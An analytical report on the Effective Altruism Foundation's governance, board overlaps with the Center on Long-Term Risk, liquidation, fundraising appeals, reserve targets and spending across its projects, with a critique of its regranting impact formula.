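# The Effective Altruism Foundation: funding, budgets and governance

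## What the foundation was and who governed it

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF; in German, Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus) was a charitable foundation in Basel, Switzerland, with sister bodies in Germany and the United States. It was part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible. EAF mainly aimed to reduce suffering, and in its later years it concentrated on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its researchers expected these risks to come mostly from advanced artificial intelligence. The foundation took over the work of two Swiss associations in 2015, began moving its research to a British charity at the end of 2021, and went into liquidation in December 2024.

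Over the years EAF and its predecessors ran five main projects:

- Raising for Effective Giving (REG) raised donations for other charities, at first from poker players.
- The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) studied s-risks. Volunteers started it in July 2013, and in 2020 it became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR).
- Sentience Politics campaigned for the interests of animals.
- Outreach spread the ideas of effective altruism through talks, camps and local groups.
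- Wild-Animal Suffering Research studied the welfare of animals living in nature.

EAF also did what charities call regranting. It accepted tax-deductible donations and passed them on to other charities that the donors had chosen.

### The legal bodies

A gift is usually tax-deductible only if the receiving charity has the right status in the donor's country. This probably explains much of EAF's legal structure, which otherwise looks elaborate for an organisation of its size.

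The oldest body was GBS Switzerland, an association (Verein) in Basel and the local chapter of the German gbs, a secular humanist foundation. A second Basel association, Effective Altruism Switzerland (EACH), worked alongside it. The Effective Altruism Foundation explains on its transparency page that there were two because EACH obtained tax-deductible status slightly earlier than GBS Switzerland, so some large early donors gave to EACH. Some employees then had contracts with EACH, and both associations paid for the same projects. In 2014 GBS Switzerland allocated CHF 615,315 of donations and EACH CHF 180,053.

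The Basel foundation replaced both GBS Switzerland and EACH. GBS Switzerland handed over all its activities and funds in November 2015 and has been inactive since. EACH dissolved on 15 December. During that year the two associations transferred CHF 295,509 to the foundation, nearly all of it from GBS Switzerland. The foundation was tax-exempt in Switzerland, and Swiss donors could support aid organisations around the world through it. It also had a Dutch tax number and published the yearly forms that the Netherlands requires of an ANBI, a public-benefit body to which Dutch taxpayers can make deductible gifts. Those forms are now among the better records of who sat on the foundation's board.

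The Effective Altruism Foundation's Berlin arm was a registered association, despite having Stiftung, the German word for foundation, in its name. The foundation's page on the Berlin arm gives the full name as Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, e.V., where e.V. stands for eingetragener Verein, or registered association. Unlike a Swiss foundation, an association has members, who normally elect its board. The Berlin association had its own statutes and German tax exemption.

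The Effective Altruism Foundation describes its American counterpart, Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc., as a tax-exempt public charity incorporated in New York. The American charity's purpose clause closely follows the Swiss one but puts research first. Its published tax returns cover 2018 to 2022. Both the American and German bodies later collected donations for CLR, much as the Swiss foundation did.

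The British charity came last, joining the register on 7 July 2021 as a charitable incorporated organisation, a corporate form without shareholders, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* page. It is recognised for Gift Aid, the scheme under which British charities reclaim tax on donations. The same page lists "EAF" and "Effective Altruism Foundation" as previous names, so the charity now called the Center on Long-Term Risk once shared the Swiss foundation's name, although the two were legally separate from the start.

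### How a Swiss foundation is controlled

In Swiss law, a foundation is a set of assets with legal personality and a fixed purpose. Dominique Jakob (2024), in *Foundations*, a set of lecture slides for the University of Zurich's law faculty, stresses that it has no members or owners, only beneficiaries. The founder gives up the assets when setting it up. The board then manages and represents the foundation, but it "cannot form a will of its own" and must carry out the founder's will as recorded in the charter. There is no general meeting that could vote the board out.

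External auditors and a public authority provide some oversight of a Swiss foundation's board. Under Art. 83b of the Swiss Civil Code, the board must appoint external auditors unless the supervisory authority grants an exemption. The Code also requires the auditors to send the authority a copy of their report. The federal authority in Bern, which is responsible for foundations of nationwide significance, supervised EAF. By Jakob's account, such an authority can issue reminders and reprimands, inspect files and, as a last resort, remove board members. But its supervision is purely legal, and it must respect the board's discretion. It could have stopped EAF from spending money outside the foundation's purpose, but it was up to the board to judge whether money did more good in poverty relief or in s-risk research.

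Article 2 of the charter defines the foundation's purpose broadly, committing it to improving the lives of "as many sentient beings as extensively as possible", using scientific methods. It specifically names evidence-based poverty reduction, the reduction of animal suffering, international cooperation and stability, responsible approaches to future technologies, and the promotion of effective altruism itself. The same text appears in the Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information*, a page from the period when EAF had its second office in Berlin rather than London, and in the Dutch filing for 2022, when research on advanced AI had become the main activity. The clause on future technologies seems to have been broad enough for the board to turn to s-risks without a new charter.

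Under Article 5, board membership was voluntary, and EAF could pay a board member only for a specific job separate from the board seat. Employees could therefore sit on the board that set staff pay. The board, or a compensation committee, was supposed to set pay at about what similar organisations paid for similar work, and high enough to live on. The ANBI page adds that EAF should avoid major differences in pay between staff members.

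The charter reserves one power for the founder, the right to change the foundation's purpose under Art. 86a of the Swiss Civil Code. Under the law in force since January 2024, the authority must make the change at the founder's request if at least ten years have passed since the foundation was established or since the founder's last such request. A charitable purpose can be replaced only by another charitable purpose. The founder cannot transfer the right or leave it to heirs, and joint founders must apply together. If the founder is a legal entity, the right lapses after 20 years at the latest. The 2024 reform also let founders reserve a similar right to change a foundation's organisation, but EAF's clause covers only the purpose.

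The reservation probably never mattered. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Investment Policy* (2019) links to the charter, and the link contains the date 24 July 2015. If the ten years ran from about then, the founder could first have asked for a new purpose in July 2025, when the foundation had already been in liquidation for seven months.

EAF did not name the founder on its transparency page or in its Dutch filings, where it quotes the reservation. Nor did it explain there how it appointed board members or how long they served. I think the second omission matters more for anyone trying to work out who controlled the money, because in a body without members, whoever appoints the board has most of the long-run control. The British charity does state that its existing trustees choose new ones by vote.

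### The board and its overlaps

The Effective Altruism Foundation's board had five members when it approved the investment policy in December 2019: Ruairí Donnelly as president, Max Daniel as vice president, David Althaus, Tobias Baumann and Linh Chi Nguyen. The foundation's *Standard form publication requirement General ANBI* for 2021 lists the same members except Baumann. The 2022 form lists Amrit Sidhu-Brar and Alfredo Parra in place of Daniel and Nguyen. Donnelly later left, and the last full board on the transparency page consists of Althaus as president, Parra as vice president and Sidhu-Brar. By the time of the liquidation notice, the foundation named only two board members, Althaus and Sidhu-Brar, as its representatives, along with a liquidator, Daniel Kestenholz.

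Many of these people also held posts in the sister organizations. The table combines EAF's lists with the board of the New York corporation and two sets of British accounts, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* for July 2021 to December 2022 and for 2024.

| Person | EAF in Basel | New York corporation | CLR, the British charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruairí Donnelly | Board in 2019, 2021 and 2022 | – | Chair of trustees, July 2021 to July 2023 |
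| Max Daniel | Board in 2019 and 2021 | – | Trustee from September 2021 |
| David Althaus | Board from 2019 to liquidation | – | – |
| Tobias Baumann | Board in 2019 | – | Trustee from December 2021 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | Board in 2019 and 2021 | – | Trustee from January 2022 |
| Amrit Sidhu-Brar | Board from 2022 to liquidation | – | Senior management, March 2023 to June 2024 |
| Alfredo Parra | Board in 2022 and on the last full list | – | – |
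| Daniel Kestenholz | Liquidator | Board | Trustee, July to September 2021 |
| Jonas Vollmer | – | Vice president | Trustee from July 2021 |
| Stefan Torges | – | President | Senior management until 2023, trustee from July 2023 |
| Tobias Pulver | – | Board | – |

Of the five people who governed EAF in December 2019, only Althaus did not become a trustee of the British charity. Once Nguyen had joined in January 2022, the charity's whole board consisted of the other four and Vollmer. (The page that lists the New York board has no date, though it includes accounts for 2022, so Vollmer, Torges and Kestenholz may not have held their American posts at exactly the same time as their British ones.)

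The shared membership is understandable, because the new charity existed to continue a project that EAF had run for years, and most of the people who understood the project had been supervising it. The overlap also shrank fairly quickly. Donnelly is the only person on the 2022 board list who was also a trustee of the charity, and Donnelly left the charity in July 2023. After that, the closest tie was Sidhu-Brar, who helped to manage CLR as a member of staff while sitting on the EAF board. Torges ran CLR's operations and community-building before becoming one of its trustees.

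Still, EAF gave CLR money and other support throughout this period. Anyone who held posts at both had a duty to each, and those duties can conflict, for instance over how much money the foundation should keep for its own work.

EAF's conflict-of-interest policy defines a conflict as a clash between someone's personal interests, or those of family, friends or other organisations, and the duty to act in EAF's best interests. It expressly includes a board member's duty to another charity. The board had to identify, disclose and manage such conflicts, but the published text contains no more specific rules, such as requiring a member with a conflict to leave the room or abstain from a vote.

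The register of interests below the policy has a single entry, "No current conflicts of interest". EAF then concedes that "these conflicts of interest have downsides", but judges that the benefits outweigh them because it values the time the current board members invest and their deep understanding of EAF's mission. Since the register lists no conflicts, the most likely explanation is that EAF wrote this defence for an earlier version of the list and left it in place when it removed the entries.

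It is harder to judge whether the register should have been empty, because the page listing the last full board, which includes Sidhu-Brar, has no date. If EAF last edited the page after June 2024, Sidhu-Brar had already left CLR's management and there may have been nothing to declare. If the last edit was earlier, the post at CLR looks like the sort of second duty that the policy describes. Neither case would show that anyone acted against the interests of either charity. The defence is reasonable for a small organisation in a specialised field, where an outsider with no ties might also have had little idea whether the research was any good. But the arrangement meant that donors had to rely more on the auditor, the authority in Bern and the board members' own integrity.

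### The move to Britain and the liquidation

CLR's research passed from the Swiss foundation to the British charity in stages. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page dates the move to the end of 2021, and the charity's accounts date it to 2021–22. But EAF wrote in its description for the Dutch authorities that in December 2021 it transferred "a part (but not all)" of its research activities in the United Kingdom, and that it intended to continue its own research in the same area while supporting the charity.

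In its filing for 2022, the Swiss-based Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) still listed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) as its own project. The project's researchers collaborated with those at an independent British charity of the same name. For a while, "CLR" could mean either one, so anyone reading the accounts for those years has to distinguish between them. EAF's paid staff fell from the equivalent of 16 full-time posts in 2021 to nine in 2022.

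On 31 December 2021 EAF gave the charity the project's office improvements, furniture and computers, which had a book value of £48,611. Handing over grants to outside researchers took longer. These grants came from the CLR Fund, a separate pot of money for work on s-risks. Up to the end of 2022 the charity recommended nine grants from the fund, all paid by EAF, and made none itself. In 2024 the charity made three grants of its own and EAF paid four more on its recommendation.

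By then EAF had little else left in Basel. It had stopped actively promoting REG in 2021, though it kept the website and some activities going. EAF said its largest programme in 2022 was support for CLR. Beyond that, it mostly served as a channel for donations to other charities.

A Swiss foundation cannot dissolve itself by a vote. Under *Art. 88* of the Swiss Civil Code, the competent authority dissolves a foundation, on application or of its own accord, if its purpose has become unattainable and a change to the charter could not save the foundation, or if its purpose has become unlawful or immoral. Jakob also lists fulfilment of the purpose and insolvency as grounds. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that EAF "opted to cease operations" in 2024, which may refer to the board's decision to stop, but formal dissolution still needed an order from the authority.

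EAF has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024. Handelsregisteramt Basel-Stadt's *Auflösung, Liquidation und Löschung juristischer Personen* (2024) explains that a foundation in liquidation continues to exist, but only to pay its debts, collect what others owe it and distribute the rest. The liquidator publishes a call to creditors and then normally has to wait 12 months before the foundation can be removed from the commercial register. The wait is three months if a licensed audit expert confirms that the foundation has paid its debts and that no third party's interests are at risk. The federal and cantonal tax authorities must also consent, which can take from a few weeks to years.

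In 2024, EAF passed both earmarked and unrestricted donations on to CLR. The German association has been inactive since 2025. On its home page, EAF now describes the whole group of organisations as inactive and encourages readers to support CLR instead.

These notices give no reason for the closure, and neither do CLR's accounts, its transparency page or the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* topic page, last revised in July 2026. The liquidation notice also doesn't mention the legal ground for the dissolution. The obvious guess, which fits the sequence of events, is that the foundation was no longer worth the cost of running, with its own audit, board and federal supervisor, after its main project had moved to another charity.

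## Annual budgets, reserves and public appeals for money

At the end of 2017, 2018 and 2019, EAF published its plans for the coming year on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, and asked readers for money. It worked out how much to ask for from its planned spending, its reserves and the number of months it wanted those reserves to last. It called the shortfall its "room for more funding":

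room for more funding = (desired months × annual budget ÷ 12) − current reserves

The formula leaves out the coming year's income. When EAF asked for $185,000 in December 2019, it already had enough money for all of 2020 and was raising money to increase its reserves. EAF wanted 18 months of reserves so that it could keep going until the next giving season, the weeks around the end of the year when many people donate. A charity with 18 months of reserves in December could receive no income for a year and still have six months of reserves when it next appealed.

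### The three targets

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | CHF 953,679 | $925,000 | $994,000 |
| Full-time equivalents | 14–19 | 12 | 7.4 |
| Reserves when EAF appealed | CHF 882,065 | $1,400,000 | $1,305,000 |
| Reserves in months, by EAF's count | 11 | 18 | 15 |
| Desired months | 18 | 24 | 18 (stretch goal: 24) |
| Amount sought | €300,000, plus about €800,000 for growth | $400,000 | $185,000 (stretch goal: $700,000) |

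EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000 comes to $82,833 a month, so its reserves of $1,305,000 would last 15.75 months, which EAF gave as 15. Eighteen months of spending would require $1,491,000, or $186,000 more than EAF had, and 24 months would require $1,988,000, or $683,000 more. EAF evidently rounded these gaps to $185,000 and $700,000.

The same calculation gives $450,000 for 2019, but the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) asked for $400,000. It planned to spend $925,000, so 24 months of reserves would have been $1,850,000, and it had $1,400,000. Rounding could explain the difference, since reserves of just under $1.45 million would round to $1.4 million and leave a gap of just over $400,000. If the reserves were exactly $1.4 million, EAF asked for $50,000 less than its method allowed.

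For 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation calculated a funding gap for each project, totalling CHF 510,000. Of this, CHF 160,000 was for Wild-Animal Suffering Research, which relied entirely on earmarked donations and ran its own fundraiser. The other projects had a combined budget of CHF 816,423 and reserves of CHF 867,065. They needed CHF 1,224,635 for 18 months, so they were CHF 357,570 short. The foundation's rounded figures for these projects add up to CHF 350,000, which matches the €300,000 target at about 1.17 francs to the euro.

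EAF described the €300,000 as the minimum it needed to continue at its current level. The further €800,000 was for new activities and possibly more staff, but EAF gave no breakdown. It was still discussing new projects, and the 2018 budget was provisional until the following February.

EAF set its reserve target by judgement and changed it every year. In 2017 it wanted 18 months of reserves and noted that many effective altruism organisations used 24. By 2018 it had reached 18 months and raised the target to 24. Keeping the 18-month target would have required $1,387,500, slightly less than EAF already had, so there would have been no funding gap. When reserves fell below 18 months in 2019, EAF made 18 months its main target again and 24 its stretch goal.

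This makes the targets a poor guide to EAF's finances. The target dropped from $400,000 to $185,000 even though EAF's reserves had fallen by $95,000 and its budget had grown. The number of months is the better figure to compare from year to year.

### Cost per employee

EAF's budget per planned full-time equivalent rose 74%, from $77,083 in 2019 to $134,324 in 2020. These figures include rent, travel and workshops, so they are well above the average salary. EAF attributed the increase to the loss of its free office space and to much higher living costs in London than in Berlin. It had moved in with Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft, a large German foundation, in 2018, and the free space was presumably there.

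The budget per post rose by about $57,000, and rent was probably a fairly small part of that. The research project's rent rose from CHF 36,662 in 2019 to CHF 107,683 in 2020, an increase of about CHF 9,600 for each of the 7.4 planned posts. Higher London pay must have contributed too, and a smaller team divides fixed costs such as accounting and software among fewer people.

The 2019 figure may also be too low, because EAF seems not to have filled all 12 posts. That year it tried to hire a research analyst for grantmaking and an operations analyst. One candidate turned down the offer, and the other appointment failed within the first few months. EAF later wrote that it should perhaps have hired more slowly and made sure it understood the roles first. By December 2019 it was describing a team of six at its London office, with some researchers still working remotely.

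### How the research project's spending turned out

The accounts of FRI, which became CLR in 2020, give some idea of how the plans worked out, although they are in francs and don't cover exactly the same things as the budgets. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Profit and Loss* for 2020 shows a deficit of CHF 225,899 in 2019 and CHF 286,468 in 2020, with revenue just under CHF 1.1 million in both years.

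More of that revenue came from other bodies in the EAF group, whose grants rose from CHF 40,208 to CHF 229,494. Other donations fell by 18%, from CHF 1,054,598 to CHF 867,048. This fall may not mean that outside support had weakened, because EAF's sister bodies also collected donations for CLR, and some of that money may have reached it as grants.

Excluding grants and scholarships, the project's operating expenses rose by 30%, from CHF 1,019,541 to CHF 1,324,509. Payroll alone rose from CHF 269,498 to CHF 461,357. CLR hired six people for its research team in 2020 and ended the year with about 10 full-time equivalents, compared with the 7.4 budgeted. The pandemic partly offset the growth in expenses, since CLR ran no research workshops and its travel costs fell from CHF 96,549 to CHF 22,343. Grants and scholarships also fell, from CHF 276,928 to CHF 50,400, but the deficit still grew.

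A charity with more than a year's money in reserve can reasonably run a deficit to hire good researchers when it finds them, and EAF had complained for years that it couldn't find enough. But the reserves shrank quickly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* put them at $950,000 in October 2020 and acknowledged that they had "decreased significantly". The Center's 2021 budget was $1,830,000 for 13.7 full-time equivalents, so the reserves would last a little over six months.

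The larger budget caused most of that drop. At the 2020 rate of spending, $950,000 would have lasted 11.5 months, about four months less than the reserves of the previous November. The new budget shortened that by another five months.

CLR now aimed for 12 months of reserves, for which it asked for $550,000, with a stretch goal of 18 months, for which it asked for $1,500,000. By the old method, the gap to 12 months was $880,000. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a new grantmaker that some CLR staff advised, had promised a contribution that CLR calculated would extend its reserves to 7.3 months. That still left a gap of roughly $720,000. CLR didn't explain why it asked for only $550,000, though it may have been counting on further gifts.

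The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Fundraiser 2020* (2020) has the label "Successfully completed!" above a list of 28 donations totaling CHF 72,849, $49,126, €8,271 and £30. Even at $1.50 per franc, euro and pound, the total would be about $171,000, less than a third of the main target. The list may omit larger gifts, or the label may only mean that the campaign was over.

### Investing the reserves

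Under its 2019 investment policy, the Effective Altruism Foundation would hold 9 to 12 months of expenses in cash and put the rest of its reserves into index funds that track the global stock market. It aimed for a long-run return of 5% a year before inflation, over at least two years. Each December it would move money between cash and shares if the cash was outside the 9-to-12-month range.

Based on the 2020 budget, this meant $745,500 to $994,000 in cash and $311,000 to $559,500 in shares. A 30% fall in share prices would have cost EAF between one and two months of spending, and a 5% return would have covered six to ten days. Either change would have been small for an organisation with 15 months of reserves.

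EAF justified the policy by saying that altruists are generally less averse to risk than ordinary investors, and linked to an essay by Brian Tomasik, one of FRI's researchers. Tomasik (2013) notes that people benefit less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, so it makes sense for them to give up some expected return for safety. But if a donor aims to prevent suffering, he argues, sparing ten animals is ten times as good as sparing one, so the donor should choose the option with the highest expected value and accept the volatility.

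Tomasik applies this mainly to large charities that can always use more money, and thinks the opposite holds for small, new ones. Their first dollars determine whether the project survives, while later dollars may pay for less suitable staff. If only a few funders will support such a charity, it is rational for them to avoid risk. Donations also tend to fall when markets do. Tomasik cites figures showing that gifts to Yale fell by 28% in 2008–09, while the market fell by 38%. A charity with money in shares can therefore lose savings and income at the same time.

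By 2019 EAF was no longer a start-up, but it was small and depended on a few donors, so much of Tomasik's warning applied to it. The cash requirement was a sensible response because it meant EAF would risk only money it didn't expect to need for at least nine months.

The later essay *Against much financial risk tolerance* makes a more general case for caution. One of its arguments is that a community's future funding is already very uncertain, and risky investments make it more so. A critic replied in the comments that philanthropists can always help one more person, so extra money loses its value more slowly for them than for an individual. The critic was mostly thinking of global health and poverty, and the reply is less convincing for an s-risk research group, which can only use extra money well if it finds suitable people to hire or fund.

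By October 2020, CLR would have had no operating reserves to invest under the policy, because nine months of its 2021 budget came to $1,372,500 and it had $950,000. CLR still told donors that it invested money it was unlikely to need soon, but by then this could only have applied to other money, such as the CLR Fund.

EAF also said it would "very strongly consider" moving surplus money to the EAF Fund (later renamed the CLR Fund) if its reserves exceeded 24 months of expenses at the end of a quarter. Under the 2019 budget, that threshold was $1,850,000. None of the reserves EAF reported in these appeals came near it, so the rule probably never had any effect.

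The rule was meant to reassure donors that EAF wouldn't hoard their money, but transferring money to the fund might not have put it to use any sooner. In December 2019 the fund had about $600,000 that EAF hadn't managed to give away, partly because EAF had failed to hire the research analyst. EAF advised people interested in the fund to donate to EAF instead. Money in the fund also couldn't easily be moved back. A year later the fund still held $576,879, and CLR could not spend any of it on its own operations, although CLR's reserves were running down.

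### How candid the appeals were

EAF was unusually willing to tell potential donors to give elsewhere. In the appeal at the end of 2018, *Our plans for 2019*, Torges and Vollmer wrote that the foundation's finances had improved a lot and that, for anyone undecided between causes or organisations, "this is a reason to donate elsewhere this year". A year later EAF recommended other options to readers who didn't share its priorities or trust its strategy, including the donor lottery, in which people pool their donations and a randomly chosen winner decides where the money goes.

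In its *Annual Review 2017*, the Effective Altruism Foundation admitted that it had grown too fast without enough long-term planning. Its staff had doubled from about 12.5 to 25 full-time equivalents during 2016 and then fallen to 18.5, half of the fall because Sentience Politics was spun off. In July 2017 it had also overestimated its own funds and so planned too optimistically. It blamed the complexity of its finances, which involved four currencies, tax exemption in five countries and large sums for other organisations, and said it had corrected the error in August.

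The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was vaguer about its fundraising mistakes in 2018. It had had promising first conversations with several major philanthropists, but most had not yet led to anything. It didn't think it had made significant mistakes, though it said it could have taken better care of the relationships. When a reader asked what it had learned, EAF said it would now agree on a plan with regular check-ins from the start. It would also spend less time pitching effective altruism and more time showing philanthropists how to use it to solve their own problems.

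None of the three appeals compared the previous year's budget with what EAF had actually spent. Donors could look for the accounts on its transparency page, but one more line in each appeal would have shown them how reliable the budgets were.

### The foundation's balance sheet

The balance sheet total of the whole Swiss foundation fell by much more than the research project's deficits. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Standard form publication requirement* for 2021 puts the total at €3,861,145 at the end of 2020 and €1,403,307 a year later. The foundation reported €1,115,916 for the end of 2022.

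These totals include everything the foundation held, whether or not it could spend the money on its own work, so they are not a measure of its reserves. In 2021 the total fell by €2,457,838, but EAF's deficit for the year was €423,270, about a sixth of that. The most likely explanation for the rest is that EAF paid out money it had been holding for other charities or for particular purposes. In 2022 the total fell by another €287,391, even though EAF had a surplus of €48,762.

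## How spending was divided between projects before and after 2019

EAF paid for the staff, offices and events of its own projects, and it passed money on to other charities. In most years, it passed on more than it spent on its own projects. But donors had usually chosen the charities, so the grants are weak evidence of EAF's priorities, which are clearer from how it divided the rest of its spending.

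### The first splits

In 2013, before the foundation existed, about 70% of its predecessors' expenses were grants to other organisations and about 25% went to Sentience Politics. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives fuller figures for the next two years on its transparency page:

| | 2014 (CHF) | Share | 2015 (CHF) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | 494,935 | 62.2% | 728,067 | 65.0% |
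| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 14.1% | 112,431 | 10.0% |
| Outreach (in 2014, movement building and operations) | 110,894 | 13.9% | 131,413 | 11.7% |
| REG | 47,812 | 6.0% | 75,166 | 6.7% |
| Research (FRI) | 29,204 | 3.7% | 72,261 | 6.5% |
| Total | 795,369 | | 1,119,338 | |

The 2014 figures are donations allocated to each project and the 2015 figures are expenses, so the two years are only roughly comparable. In 2014 donors could name the international charities they wanted to support, and the board followed all of these wishes.

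Excluding grants, research received 9.7% of the money for the group's own projects in 2014 and 18.5% in 2015, the smallest share in both years. Sentience Politics' share fell from 37% to 29%.

### The board's choice in 2016

The 2016 figures cover only EAF's own four projects. They separate money that donors had earmarked for a project from money the board could allocate freely.

| | Allocated by the board (CHF) | Earmarked by donors (CHF) | Share of both |
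|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | 438,622 | 52,394 | 39% |
| Outreach | 279,592 | 50,672 | 26% |
| Sentience Politics | 90,630 | 134,687 | 18% |
| REG | 69,073 | 134,621 | 16% |
| Total | 877,918 | 372,375 | |

Donors earmarked 14% of restricted gifts for FRI, while the board gave it half of the unrestricted money. FRI received CHF 491,016 in total. It would have received about CHF 176,000 if the board had divided the unrestricted money in the same proportions as donors divided theirs.

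The board didn't necessarily override its donors. Earmarked gifts made up only 30% of the money, and donors who left the choice to EAF may have cared more about research. EAF said it had considered donors' interests and preferences, how effective each project was, and how much more money each project could use. REG and Sentience Politics had already received most of the earmarked money, which was a good reason to give them less of the rest.

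The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) couldn't spend most of the money it received in 2016. Its *Annual Financial Statement 2016* shows donations of CHF 565,148, which include some income beyond the gifts in the table, and operating expenses of CHF 245,154. The surplus was CHF 315,703. It nearly equals the extra money from the board only by coincidence, but its size means that the board's preference for research mostly built up reserves in the first year. At the end of 2017, FRI had enough money for 16 months, compared with 11 months for EAF's community and fundraising work.

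The same statement lists the foundation's eight board members in June 2017. Lukas Gloor (the president), Caspar Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann wrote for FRI, and Max Daniel gave talks on its work. So half of the board that divided the money between projects was by then closely involved in one of them. But Oesterheld, Baumann and Daniel only joined the board in 2017, so their involvement with FRI can't explain the 2016 allocation.

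### Whether earmarks made a difference

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) let donors earmark gifts for single projects until late 2018. In its plans for 2018, it warned that earmarking "may not always make a counterfactual difference", because its staff shared an office and discussed strategy together, but added that it often would.

An earmarked donation can fail to increase a project's funding. If a donor had given another CHF 50,000 for FRI in 2016, the board could have cut its own contribution to FRI from CHF 438,622 to CHF 388,622 and spent the difference on outreach. FRI would have had as much as before, and the donor would in effect have paid for outreach.

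The board can offset an earmarked gift only by withdrawing unrestricted money from the same project. REG received CHF 69,073 of unrestricted money in 2016, so an extra CHF 100,000 earmarked for REG would have left it at least CHF 30,927 better off, even if the board had withdrawn all the unrestricted money. Earmarking also makes a difference for work that the board would otherwise drop. EAF said that processing tax-deductible donations and its work on development aid would be among the first activities it would cut if money ran short, so earmarked gifts for those were particularly likely to matter. The board could not offset gifts to Wild-Animal Suffering Research, because that project had a separate budget funded entirely by earmarked gifts.

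Torges and Vollmer announced that, for 2019, donors could no longer earmark gifts for projects such as REG or FRI, though EAF might make exceptions for large donations. They gave no reason. The change simplified things and probably made little difference for many gifts, but a donor who liked the poker fundraising and had doubts about s-risk research could no longer support only the fundraising without an exception.

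The Center on Long-Term Risk still recorded externally restricted donations for the research project, of CHF 227,775 in 2019 and CHF 35,556 in 2020. These may have been large gifts under the exception, or gifts for the EAF Fund.

### Fewer projects

Of the three budgets in EAF's appeals, only the first, the provisional one for 2018, showed each project separately:

| | Budget (CHF) | Share | Full-time equivalents |
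|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | 318,188 | 33% | 5–9 |
| Community | 268,571 | 28% | 3–4 |
| Philanthropy | 229,664 | 24% | 3–4 |
| Wild-Animal Suffering Research | 137,257 | 14% | 2.5 |

Community was the new name for Outreach. Philanthropy combined REG, regranting and advice to major donors. The budget leaves out money EAF passed on to other charities. Research was now the largest project. Excluding the separately funded wild-animal work, its share was 39%, the same as its share of donations in 2016.

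It is hard to tell how closely EAF followed this plan. It stopped recording expenses by project in 2018 because its work had become more integrated, so any breakdown of that year's spending by project is partly an estimate. EAF estimated that REG and regranting cost $171,263 in 2018, down from $289,618 in 2017. With the franc close to the dollar, the 2018 figure is about a quarter less than the Philanthropy budget, even though it includes the cost of some unsuccessful attempts to find donors elsewhere.

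Early in 2017 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) abandoned an attempt to expand Sentience Politics, one of its animal projects, internationally. In June it announced that the project would split into two independent organisations. One kept the name and ran ballot campaigns in Switzerland. The other, the Sentience Institute, took over the research on animal advocacy, with a start-up grant of $60,000 from EAF. EAF was pleased with the result but called the negotiations unnecessarily long and strenuous. It continued to help Sentience Politics with administration, fundraising and legal matters, and Jonas Vollmer and Tobias Pulver stayed on that organisation's board as volunteers.

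EAF kept the wild-animal research longer because it considered this one of its strongest research niches. In 2019 the project merged with another group, Utility Farm, to form the independent Wild Animal Initiative.

EAF then handed most of its community building in the German-speaking countries to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Local Effective Altruism Network and the local groups themselves. It also finished its campaign for more and better development aid from the city of Zurich. In November 2019, 70% of voters accepted a counterproposal that raised the city's aid budget from about $3 million to about $8 million a year. EAF estimated that the campaign cost roughly $25,000, a very small share of its recorded spending, plus $190,000 for what its staff could otherwise have achieved.

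EAF kept REG but decided not to expand it. EAF had concluded that research on worst-case risks from AI was more neglected than fundraising and suited EAF better, and that effective altruism was less short of money than before. The fundraising also didn't help much with EAF's new priorities. At the end of 2018, EAF expected only about 15% of the donations it raised to go to work on the long-term future, and it thought its fundraising approach was poorly suited to financing individual scholars and little-known research groups.

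### What REG raised

REG and regranting together brought in $9,968,506 for other charities in 2018, of which 40% went to global health and development, 32% to long-term causes, 23% to animal welfare and 6% to other causes. Some of this money never passed through EAF, because REG also counted gifts that poker players made directly to the charities it recommended.

EAF estimated that $5.16 million of the money REG raised in 2018 would not have been given without it. REG raised about $7.5 million in total, mostly through the Double Up Drive, a December campaign in which some donors matched the gifts of others. The drive raised $5,437,174, and EAF took credit for 60% of it: all the matching funds, because the matching donors had learned about effective altruism through REG, and about a fifth of the other gifts.

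EAF was less cautious about the remaining $2.0 million, crediting REG with about $1.9 million of it. This assumes that almost none of these donors would have discovered effective giving without REG. EAF admitted that some probably would have, but thought the effect fairly minor because REG was so prominent in poker.

Even half of the $5.16 million would far exceed REG's costs, which EAF estimated at $68,505 in expenses and $150,000 for the other work its staff could have done. The result also owed a lot to earlier work, since in 2018 EAF mostly maintained existing relationships and didn't look for many new donors. Over its whole life, REG spent a little over $500,000 and raised, by EAF's count, more than $14 million that donors would not otherwise have given.

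### Why regranting looked so weak

EAF also regranted $2,494,210 in 2018, from 5,867 donations. It could not legally promise to forward a gift to the donor's chosen charity, but said it had always given great weight to donors' wishes. The regranting service raised over €19 million between 2014 and 2021. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, credited EAF with directing $2,049,761 to its recommended charities in 2017, more than any of the other six groups on its list.

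People who used the service had already decided to give, so EAF asked how much less they would have given without a tax deduction. If a donor gives *A* and has a marginal tax rate of *t*, EAF's estimate of the gift without the deduction was:

*C* = *A* × √(1 − *t*)

EAF used a tax rate of 33% for Germany. A German donor who gave $100 would thus have given about $82 without the deduction, and regranting gets credit for the other $18. The credit was about $9 per $100 for Swiss donors and $21 for Dutch ones. In total it came to $385,609, or 15.5% of the money regranted. EAF then subtracted its costs:

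$385,609 − $102,758 in expenses − $225,000 in opportunity costs = $57,851

The net benefit depends heavily on the opportunity cost of staff time. EAF valued a year of it at $250,000, a "crude estimate" based on someone taking a very well-paid job in order to donate. At half that value, the net benefit would have been $170,351.

The formula also seems wrong. EAF assumed a price elasticity of −1, meaning that when giving becomes more expensive, people cut their gifts just enough to keep their own total cost the same. A German donor who gives $100 and gets $33 back in tax pays $67. Without the deduction, this donor would still pay $67, so the charity would lose $33. EAF calculated a loss of $18 because it treated the total cost of the gift as its price, instead of the cost of each dollar given.

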